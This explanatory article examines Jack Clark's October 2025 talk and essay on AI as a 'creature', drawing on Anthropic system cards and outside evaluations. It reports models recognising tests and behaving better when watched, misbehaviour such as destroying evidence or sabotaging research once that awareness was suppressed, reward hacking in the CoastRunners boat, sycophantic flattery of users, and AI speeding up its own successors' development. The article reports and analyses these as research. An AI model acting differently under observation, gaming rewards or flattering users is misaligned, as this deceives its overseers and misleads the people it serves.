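# Jack Clark's "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear": the October 2025 talk and essay

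## What was the talk, and how did it become an essay?

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) is a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the essay he based on it. He gave the talk on 5 October 2025 as the closing session of The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, on the future of AI. Eight days later he published the essay in Import AI, his newsletter about AI research. Clark argued that AI systems are more like creatures than tools and that they may come to design their own successors. He also asked the public to force companies like his to disclose much more about what they build.

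Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier lab, one of the companies, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. Clark was warning about a technology his own company sells, and the first person to question him after the talk raised this point.

### Jack Clark and his stake in Anthropic

Clark came to AI from journalism. He wrote for The Register and Bloomberg BusinessWeek, according to the OECD's biographical note *Jack Clark*, and in the essay he recalls spending years writing about datacentres and the software that ran on them. In 2012, researchers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network that used more data and computing power than earlier attempts. Clark says he became a worse journalist after that, because he spent his time printing out and reading research papers. He joined OpenAI soon after its founding, became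 its policy director, and worked there with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Both were among the seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy when he gave the talk. His work has mostly been explaining AI, first to readers and later to governments, and he co-chaired an OECD working group on how to classify AI systems.

Clark also held 242,271,840 shares in Anthropic, about 1.4% of the company, according to the stock-market flotation filing cited by Nick Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The other six co-founders held nearly the same. At the offer price of $83 a share, his stake was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). Howard Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a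 multi-billionaire*, put the figure at $23.3 billion five days after the shares began trading. Lake adds that Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity but can revoke the pledge.

Those sums date from a year after the talk, when Anthropic was still a private company. But Clark's fortune already depended on Anthropic's. He tells readers that he feels responsible for his company's role but does not mention his shares. It is hard to say which way this financial interest pushes him. A founder gains when customers and investors believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. He may also gain from regulation, and soon after the essay appeared, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation. But a founder stands to lose from the kind of disclosure Clark asked for, since it could expose the company to lawsuits, as Clark acknowledged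 in the question session.

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, a unit for studying the risks of AI, and put Clark in charge as Head of Public Benefit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), the institute took in three existing teams, one of which studies how AI could help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic said the goal was to tell the world what the company learns while building frontier systems. One of the questions it listed was who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The institute's goal is close to what Clark had called for in Berkeley, except that the institute is voluntary and he had asked the public to compel disclosure.

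### The Curve

The Curve began in 2024 as a gathering of 220 people. The Golden Gate Institute for AI and Manifund hosted the second edition from 3 to 5 October 2025 at Lighthaven, a cluster of houses in Berkeley used as a conference venue. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) invited applications for 250 places, and about 350 people came. The organisers chose them, by invitation or application, for a mix of views and professions. Some sessions were on the record, and others followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

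The conference speakers were a varied group. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave a talk on the next century, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave one on AI in schools. Sam Liccardo, a congressman from the San Francisco Peninsula, sat for an interview. So did Joe Allen of War Room, a writer close to Steve Bannon who opposes AI on largely religious grounds. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, which is among the most detailed accounts of the conference, Eli Pariser judged Allen's session the most crowded of the weekend. Pariser wrote *The Filter Bubble* and co-directs New_ Public, a nonprofit that works on online communities.

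The organisers did want agreement on one point, though, and wrote that the participants would all expect AI to be a transformative technology. A few sceptics came anyway, including Sayash Kapoor, who holds that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread with the usual friction and delay. Still, Clark was speaking to people who already accepted much of what he had to say about the pace of progress. He knew this, and told them he expected the technology to go further than anyone thought, except perhaps the people in front of him.

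In Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, the AI newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, compared leaving the conference to coming back from the Moon. People at Lighthaven were asking what would happen if the technology worked, while people elsewhere were asking whether the AI boom was a bubble about to burst.

The politics of AI were also unsettled. In July the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have suspended state AI laws. On 29 September, four days before the conference opened, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Transformer reported Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Nobody at The Curve seems to have thought the matter was settled, and Liccardo expected Congress to pass some form of preemption, a federal rule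 that overrides state laws. Pariser reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others were launching a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to oppose AI regulation. Other people who had become rich from AI were funding safety work. Hashim wrote that political spending by AI companies risked distorting public information and governance, and that this concerned many at the conference. Clark says in the essay that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. He names nobody and is talking about persuasion rather than elections, so the remark cannot fairly be read as a reference to the super PAC or to any particular company.

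### How the room took it

Clark spoke on the Sunday, as the sun began to set, and Hashim moderated. Hashim summarized the talk for his readers in one sentence, saying that Clark is optimistic about how far the technology can advance and is scared for that reason. The summary is accurate but leaves out the last part of the talk, where Clark turns to what the public should demand.

In the exchange that followed, according to Pariser, the first questioner asked why Clark was building the company and its systems if he was so afraid. Clark answered that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to understand the dangers there. By reporting them openly, he said, it can alert politicians and the public and so bring about the regulation that would keep AI development under control. He conceded that Anthropic was nearing the point where this mission would conflict with its own survival, because some of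 the harms it might reveal could also expose it to legal risk. He lightly floated the idea of a liability shield to protect a company that blows the whistle on itself.

Pariser found Clark likeable and sincere, but thought the strategy one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard. He compared it to worrying about climate change and therefore founding Shell to compete with Exxon, while being open about the harm so that all oil companies end up regulated. The comparison is unfair to Clark in one respect. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide without owning an oil company, whereas much of the evidence about how frontier models behave comes from the labs that train them, and Clark's answer depends on that. But the answer does not address Pariser's main worry, which was about capital. He estimated that staying at the frontier would cost around $100 billion, and observed that investors who supply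 such sums generally get what they want from a business. He saw merit in having an ethically driven company in the race, but doubted that it could stay ethically driven.

Other reactions were warmer. One listener praised both the talk and the answers, even though they think Clark and Anthropic's policy team hedge too much on other occasions. These reactions don't show what the 350 people thought overall, because most of them wrote nothing about the session.

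Clark later wrote about the weekend in *Reflections on The Curve*, a collection of short pieces by attendees in the organisers' newsletter, Second Thoughts. He was struck by an overlap between two groups that seldom meet, the hard right and the Bay Area community that works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend. Both groups feared that AI could damage society so badly that it should be deployed with great care, and Clark thought they might form a coalition.

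### The published text

The essay came out on 13 October as the lead item in issue 431 of the newsletter Import AI, under a heading Clark uses for occasional longer pieces. The rest of the issue had the usual notes, on a Federal Reserve forecast, chatbots that flatter their users, and AI-designed proteins that get past the screening of DNA orders. Clark also posted about his argument on social media. According to Mathew Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he wrote that the world would bend around AI as things bend around a black hole.

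Clark presents the text as the remarks he gave at the conference, and it still reads like speech, with references to "this audience" and "this weekend". It has five headed parts:

1. In "Children in the Dark", Clark compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really are creatures.
2. "Why Do I Feel Like This" is the story of his career, told as the reluctant conversion of a sceptic who kept seeing more computing power produce more capable systems.
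3. "Technological Optimism" sets out his belief that very powerful AI can be built and may arrive soon, since he sees no technical obstacle in the way.
4. In "Appropriate Fear" he explains why this alarms him: developers cannot yet get AI systems to behave quite as they want, and the systems are starting to help build the next ones.
5. "Listening and Transparency" contains the policy, which is to ask people what worries them about AI and to make the companies publish the relevant data.

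Clark bases the second part on the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that his own company, Anthropic, had released the month before. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, risks and test results. Clark points to the card's evidence that situational awareness had risen sharply. Situational awareness is a model's ability to recognise what it is and what circumstances it is in, and it does not imply consciousness.

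The question session included a discussion of whether Clark's argument needs AI systems to be sentient. He added a preamble to the published version to say that it does not. Newsletter readers therefore see this qualification first, whereas the audience at Lighthaven heard it after he had talked about the creatures.

The preamble is the only part of the question session that Clark included in the published essay. The essay omits the challenge about why he builds what he fears, his answer, and the idea of a liability shield. Its readers therefore see the demand that companies disclose more, but not Clark's admission that disclosure could land his own company in court. That admission would have helped them judge how much Anthropic could be expected to disclose without being forced.

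The organisers later released videos of the talks they had recorded. In Pariser's retelling of the talk, the child turns on the light and finds monsters, and Clark is afraid of "scheming" models. Neither word is in the published text. Pariser was paraphrasing, so the words may well be his own, but they make the image more hostile than it is in the essay. Clark wrote of "creatures", which he calls powerful and somewhat unpredictable, and which he hopes people can learn to tame and live with.

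## Why does Clark call AI a "real and mysterious creature"?

The phrase draws on the story that opens the essay. As a child, Clark feared the shapes in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light, he saw only a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. In 2025, he writes, the room is the planet, and turning on the light reveals real creatures, the AI systems of today and those still to come.

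Clark says many people badly want the creatures to be a pile of clothes, and would like everyone to turn the light off and go back to sleep. He means people who call AI just a tool or just a machine. He says anyone who believes the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", because people can only understand it, tame it and live with it if they first admit that it exists.

That claim is too strong, because someone who thinks of AI as a machine may still test it with great care, as engineers test aircraft, and may find the same faults that Clark would. His argument needs only the more modest claim that people who take AI for a simple and predictable machine will test it too little and trust it too much. He supports this by claiming that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, that they cannot fully explain or predict the results, and that the systems increasingly register what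 they are.

### Grown, not made

Programmers write the code that trains a large language model, but they don't write the model's behaviour. The training process runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that text well. A later stage rewards the kinds of answers that people, or other AI models, rate highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes this sequence, from training on public web pages and other data to training meant to produce a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Clark compares the work to gardening. He says developers set the right starting conditions and put a scaffold in the ground, and something grows that is more complex than they could have designed.

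Developers therefore learn much of what a model does by testing it after training, and they cannot always explain what they find. Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to remark that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic released the model, it wrote that it did not fully understand why. Its best guess was that it had expanded its safety training to include situations similar to some of the tests.

One critic on X, whom Ingram quotes, thought Clark was mystifying ordinary engineering. The critic wrote that language models predict the next piece of text from patterns in their training data, as their makers built them to do, and that nobody calls air travel or the stock market mystical just because no single person can predict them. This is a fair complaint about the word "mysterious". But the stock market is an odd example, since nobody calls it a simple and predictable machine either, which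 is the description of AI that Clark rejects. Engineers designed the training process, but they did not design the habit of calling out tests and could only guess at its cause.

Anthropic found patterns in the internal activity of an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with a sense of being tested, but they accounted for only a small part of the trial-to-trial variation in whether the model voiced suspicion or misbehaved. The researchers wrote that they did not yet understand the underlying mechanisms. So Clark's claim that developers do not fully understand their models holds, even though they can read part of what goes on inside them.

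### The hammer and the question of sentience

Clark uses a second image to illustrate the claim that AI systems register what they are. He imagines a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says that it is a hammer, and how interesting that is. He adds that the bigger and more complicated the systems become, the more they seem to display awareness that they are things.

Clark sets sentience aside in the preamble because he treats situational awareness as a symptom of something very complex inside the model that nobody can fully explain or predict. This frightens him whether the model is role-playing a person or has some real self-awareness. His position is coherent, because a model that behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use creates the same problem for its testers whether or not it has any experiences.

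Clark's language becomes less cautious as he discusses Sonnet 4.5. He first says that the tool sometimes seems to act as though it is aware that it is a tool. Two sentences later, he describes staring at the pile of clothes in the dark and being "sure it is coming to life". This changes his opening image, in which the light was on and the creature had been real all along, to one in which a real pile of clothes is turning into a creature. He later calls the system "increasingly self-aware" and infers that it will surely come to think about how it might want its successors to be.

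*AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), a post on the philosophers' blog Daily Nous, opened with Clark's sentence about self-awareness. The trade publication The Stack picked out the phrase "real and mysterious creature" in a report that called Clark's piece rambling.

"Self-aware" could fit the preamble if it means only that a system has accurate information about itself and that this information affects its behaviour, which requires no inner experience. "Coming to life" can't be read that way. Clark's use of the phrase encourages his audience to feel that AI systems are coming to life, even though, by his own account, they don't need to believe it.

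### What the tests of Sonnet 4.5 found

Clark posted two graphs alongside the essay and, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2*, called them the two empirical facts he was trying to grapple with. Ingram describes the first as showing coding accuracy rising from Google's Gemini 2.5 to Sonnet 4.5, which scored about 82%, and the second as showing situational awareness scores of below 4% for Anthropic's Opus model and about 12% for Sonnet 4.5.

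The second graph very probably comes from the Sonnet 4.5 system card, which has a chart comparing Claude models on evaluation awareness. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, and sometimes says, that it is being tested. This is the part of situational awareness that testers can count, and it is much narrower than a model knowing what it is, as the hammer in Clark's analogy does.

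Anthropic got its figures from automated audits. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4.1, received one of about 400 short scenario descriptions and acted it out, playing the user or simulating a workplace to see whether Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave. In some scenarios, a simulated user asked for help with a crime. In others, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to do harm on its own initiative. The auditor typically sent 60 or more messages per audit. Opus 4.1 also graded the results, and researchers spent dozens of hours reading transcripts. Early signs suggested that Sonnet 4.5 was recognising the tests, so Anthropic added a filter to reject obviously unrealistic messages. The filter cut evaluation awareness by about a quarter and raised misaligned behaviour (conduct its makers did not want) by about 5%.

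In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along with a scenario or called it suspicious. One simulated user kept voicing strong political opinions and dropping them at the first reply. The third time, the model answered that people do not change their minds that way and that it thought the user was testing it. Anthropic says the model often made such remarks but usually did not identify the scenario as a formal safety evaluation. The model's reasoning could also be poor. In one transcript it was right to be suspicious, but its reasons included that it was working autonomously and could edit configuration files, both of which are fairly common in real use.

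Two outside organisations saw the same change. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 commented unprompted on being in a test 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, counted unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1. It also found no strategic deception by the new model, whereas comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. But Apollo said it could not rule out that the model deceived less partly because it recognised the tests.

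Clark leaves out an improvement reported in the same document. Sonnet 4.5 did more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's main measure of misaligned behaviour. But if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

To find out, Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing the suspicion. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with ideas such as fake content or a fictional scenario, weakened them, and reran the tests. One set of tests used 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as destroying evidence. Without this intervention, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. When the researchers weakened the patterns, it misbehaved in at most 8 to 9% of the situations, and in 5% or fewer for most of the patterns. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%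 with nothing suppressed. Sonnet 4.5 still never misbehaved when the researchers instead weakened ten randomly chosen patterns, so the misbehavior probably didn't come from general disruption to the model.

Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved for other reasons. Anthropic thought this didn't necessarily mean the model was scheming, since recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

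Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, was less reassured. He pointed out that a model can become less suspicious without becoming confident that nobody is testing it, and that a confident model might behave worse. This is a limit of the experiment, and nobody has a simple way to create that confidence in a test.

### Noticing a test and saying so

Anthropic's own, less mysterious explanation of the 13% is that the model generally commented on scenarios that a human reader would also have found very odd. It didn't comment on many less obvious ones. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, likewise said that the tests the model called out were obviously fake.

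This makes the finding far less eerie, but it does not help the testers much. They use extreme situations because dangerous habits would show up there, and if models can recognise those situations as tests, the results reveal less about real use. Testers also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* compares this to expecting a student to tell the exam supervisor about cheating.

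More importantly for Clark's argument, the UK institute also found that Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when asked directly to sort tests from real use. Mowshowitz takes this to support the idea that the new model had become more willing to voice its suspicions but no better at forming them. Anthropic holds a similar view, though it found that the internal signs of suspicion grew stronger during training. Clark is therefore right that the "signs" of situational awareness had jumped, but his claim that the system is increasingly self-aware goes beyond these test results.

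His remark that bigger systems display more awareness also fits the figures poorly. Opus is Anthropic's more capable line of models, but Opus 4.1's outputs mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4's did in the UK institute's scenarios. Differences in training probably matter at least as much as size.

Models released since then have continued the trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, the model voiced suspicion in about 6% of audit transcripts. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 13%, because Anthropic had changed the scenarios, the auditor and the judge. In the new audits, Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than the earlier models tested alongside it. Anthropic called the level concerning, although it had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

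Anthropic also tested whether Sonnet 5 could tell audits from real work by Anthropic staff. It could when the auditor had invented the whole conversation. When testers built the scenario from a real work session, the model's internal activity no longer distinguished the audit from real work, although the model still did better than chance when asked to rate how realistic the session was. More realistic tests therefore help, but Anthropic notes that it may have no real sessions to build tests from for some of the most dangerous situations.

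Before Sonnet 5, Anthropic had seen high rates of evaluation awareness, in some kinds of scenario, in two more capable models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 was about as aware as Mythos 5 when judged by internal activity, but less aware when judged by the models' own ratings of realism. Anthropic worries that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. Clark was right to single out this behaviour in 2025, when it was much easier to dismiss as a side effect of badly designed tests.

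### A creature or a tool?

Some readers were more interested in the author than in the creature. Alberto Romero (2025), in *On the Psychology of AI People*, argued that Clark's view is the norm inside AI labs and that outsiders can read it in three ways:

- Clark is marketing his company. David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is a version of this. Romero accepts that marketing plays some part but thinks it unserious to treat it as the main motive.
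- Clark is correct, and people in the labs have seen things that the public has not. Romero likens them to the crowd at Fátima in 1917 who believed they had witnessed a miracle of the sun and tried to warn everyone else.
- Clark is sincere but mistaken, because of the singular psychology of people who work in AI labs. An outsider may then judge better than an insider.

Romero's comparison with Fátima fits parts of Clark's essay, such as the early-morning calls in which he tells Dario Amodei that he worries Amodei keeps being right, but it doesn't fit the evidence on testing. Anthropic published its figures, and two outside organisations found the same jump with their own tests. Clark's psychology may well explain why he sees a creature in those figures, but it doesn't show whether he is right to see one.

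Others liked the essay for its candour. The Marginal Revolution post *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) called it remarkable and unlike what one usually reads from a tech leader. Mowshowitz credits the post to the economist Tyler Cowen, and says Cowen rightly takes it as established that the systems are becoming self-aware, while keeping this separate from the question of sentience. Ingram found it refreshing that someone so senior would share such thoughts, and admirable that he would raise concerns about the speed of progress, but did not claim to know whether Clark was right about everything. Someone who thinks AI is a tool could agree with this praise, because it is for speaking openly.

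The most developed case for seeing AI as a tool comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published before Clark's talk. They call AI a normal technology, which they intend as a description of AI now, a forecast for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

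Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI is simple or predictable, so they are closer to Clark than the labels suggest. One of their examples is a program that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee, people adopt them slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and regulation often enforces that caution. The same unpredictability alarms Clark because he expects the systems to become far more capable very soon. The two sides disagree more about whether institutions will hold AI back until people understand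 it than about what AI is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures based on the fear of losing control of a superintelligence will make matters worse. They prefer policy that reduces uncertainty about AI and makes society more resilient to its failures. Clark warns that people who deny the creature are sure to lose, but he does not consider what harm might follow from believing in the creature if it does not exist.

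## Why is Clark both optimistic and afraid?

Clark's optimism is about how far and how fast AI will advance. In the essay he contrasts technology pessimists, who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, with technology optimists, who think people can build it and that it might arrive soon. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A technology optimist in this sense may still expect things to turn out badly, so Clark's fear doesn't contradict his optimism. He would have much less to fear if he expected AI to stall.

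### A decade of surprises

Clark describes himself as a natural sceptic who gave in to the evidence. After the image-recognition result of 2012 came AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go player after playing the equivalent of thousands of years of games on computers. At OpenAI he watched colleagues put more and more computing power into the first GPT language models, and new abilities kept appearing as the models grew. He says the scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power and data that go into a model and how well it predicts text, were borne out by results.

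Clark now sees no technical obstacle to further progress and expects it to continue as long as companies pay for it. He estimates that frontier labs spent tens of billions of dollars on AI training infrastructure in 2025 and would spend hundreds of billions in 2026.

The track record is good evidence, because people who predicted a stall had been wrong for ten years. The spending is weaker evidence, because it shows what the labs believe, and investors have been wrong about technology before. Clark's division of the world into optimists and pessimists also leaves out people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to matter as much as electricity did but to spread slowly.

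Clark says he is an optimist about alignment too, then adds that success isn't certain. He supports his confidence about the pace of progress with a decade of history, but offers no comparable evidence for his confidence that people can align the resulting systems. His examples of how AI systems behave all count against that second belief.

### The boat race

Clark's first fear is that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. He says they develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and behave strangely when those goals don't match what people want in the situation. His example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post he wrote with Dario Amodei.

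The researchers were using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, set by a rule called the reward function. They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people would say is about finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well, and used the score as the reward.

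The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) later used the same boat to explain when this kind of failure can occur. Designers often add small rewards on the way to a goal because a program learns slowly if it gets nothing until the end. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest case, that means giving every position on the course a value and paying the boat only for the change:

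reward for a move = value of the new position − value of the old position

A boat that circles back to its starting point then scores nothing for the lap, because the gains and losses cancel out. In CoastRunners, the boat hit three more targets on each lap of the lagoon, so another lap always raised the score.

Clark's retelling is slightly more sinister than the original. In his version, the boat sets itself on fire so that it can hit the target again, whereas in the 2016 post the program scored well despite the fires. The example shows that capable people can choose the wrong score and not notice until a program exploits it. It doesn't show that smarter systems develop more complicated goals, because this program had one very simple goal, which its designers had given it by mistake.

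### Is a chatbot like the boat?

Clark asks whether the boat differs from a language model trained on some confusing reward function that roughly tracks helpfulness, and answers, parodying a chatbot's eager style, that it doesn't.

Clark has a friend who has manic episodes. The friend will announce that he is applying to work in Antarctica, or that he will sell his things, drive out of state and start a new life. Clark tells him that it's a bad idea and that he should go to sleep and call tomorrow if he still feels the same way. Clark says a modern AI system would tell the friend he was absolutely right. He doesn't report trying this on a model, but the same issue of his newsletter summarises a study of how models flatter people who ask for advice.

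Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or meant to do. Clark quotes their main result, that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because in one of the tests the human rate was zero. That test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers picked only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have produced about the same result, so this test can't separate flattery from bad judgement. The test on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence, because people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so far more often.

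The Decoder picked out a typical case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the user's behaviour. People who got the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Nobody talked to a neutral model, so some of that gap may come from the disapproval. *Science* published the study in March 2026. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the headline figure at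 49%. It also adds an experiment in which the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person, and flattery had much the same effect.

Participants liked being flattered, and this is the finding that best supports Clark's comparison. They rated the approving replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so a model can raise its score by flattering people, much as the boat could by circling. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened. In 2016 Clark and Amodei had suggested human feedback as one remedy for the boat, and thought a very small amount might have been enough. That might well have worked for the boat, but in chatbots human feedback has itself become a faulty reward function.

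Unlike the boat program, which learned only from its score, a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing about what people want before anyone starts rewarding it, and its developers can train it to disagree. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested also varied, although The Decoder notes that even the least flattering one affirmed users far more often than people did. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not Sonnet 4.5. They did not cover how a model answers someone in a manic episode. Clark is right that models tend to affirm users, but he is guessing at how one would reply to his friend.

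### "Bits of the next AI"

Clark is also afraid because he can see a path to AI systems that design their successors. He gives the stages in rough two-year steps:

- Around 2021, AI was useless for AI development.
- Around 2023, it sped up programmers a little.
- In October 2025, it was improving "bits of the next AI", with increasing autonomy. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were speeding up the labs' developers, and AI systems were starting to write significant pieces of the software used to train later ones.
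- Self-improving AI, which designs and builds its own successors with little or no human help, had not arrived.

He then asks where things will be in one or two years. Up to 2025, people decided what to build and AI helped them build it. The last stage is a less obvious next step than the list makes it look, because a system that designs its own successor also has to decide which ideas are worth testing and whether the results are any good.

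Clark then says that the system now beginning to design its successor is increasingly self-aware, and that it will therefore "surely" come to think, independently of people, about how it might want to be designed. That conclusion doesn't follow from his evidence, which was that Sonnet 4.5 often said it was being tested. A system can recognise its circumstances without having any preference about them, and even if it has preferences about a task, it may have none about its successors. Clark himself weakens the claim almost immediately, saying that AI does not do this today and that he cannot rule out that it will want to in the future.

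That weaker claim is reasonable and enough to justify looking for the problem. But Clark could have made a better argument from his own example of the boat, which went wrong without any self-awareness. If an AI system writes part of the training software for the next model and gets the reward function slightly wrong, the next model may learn the wrong goal even though no system wanted anything. As AI does more of the work, fewer people might notice such a mistake.

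### What happened in the following year

The best-known measure of how quickly AI is moving along Clark's path comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is:

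p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so a two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR put the time horizon of Sonnet 4.5, the model Clark was talking about, at 1 hour 53 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the figure for Sonnet 4.5. METR had already warned that its older tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16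 hours. The two figures imply a fourteenfold rise in under fourteen months, which matches the reported doubling time, but the change of tasks could have raised or lowered that ratio.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of their length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement in ability could lengthen a model's horizon a lot in that range. Above it, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progress since Sonnet 4.5 has been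 on these longer tasks, which makes it more impressive.

All this mostly concerns tasks where a computer can check the answer, and models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and an AI system would have to make similar choices to design its own successor.

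METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether all this makes the labs faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the start of the faster period to October 2025, the month of Clark's talk.

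Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep confidential information from other developers. This is awkward for a company whose co-founder had asked the public to force it to disclose more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

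In a small METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, though on a single task.

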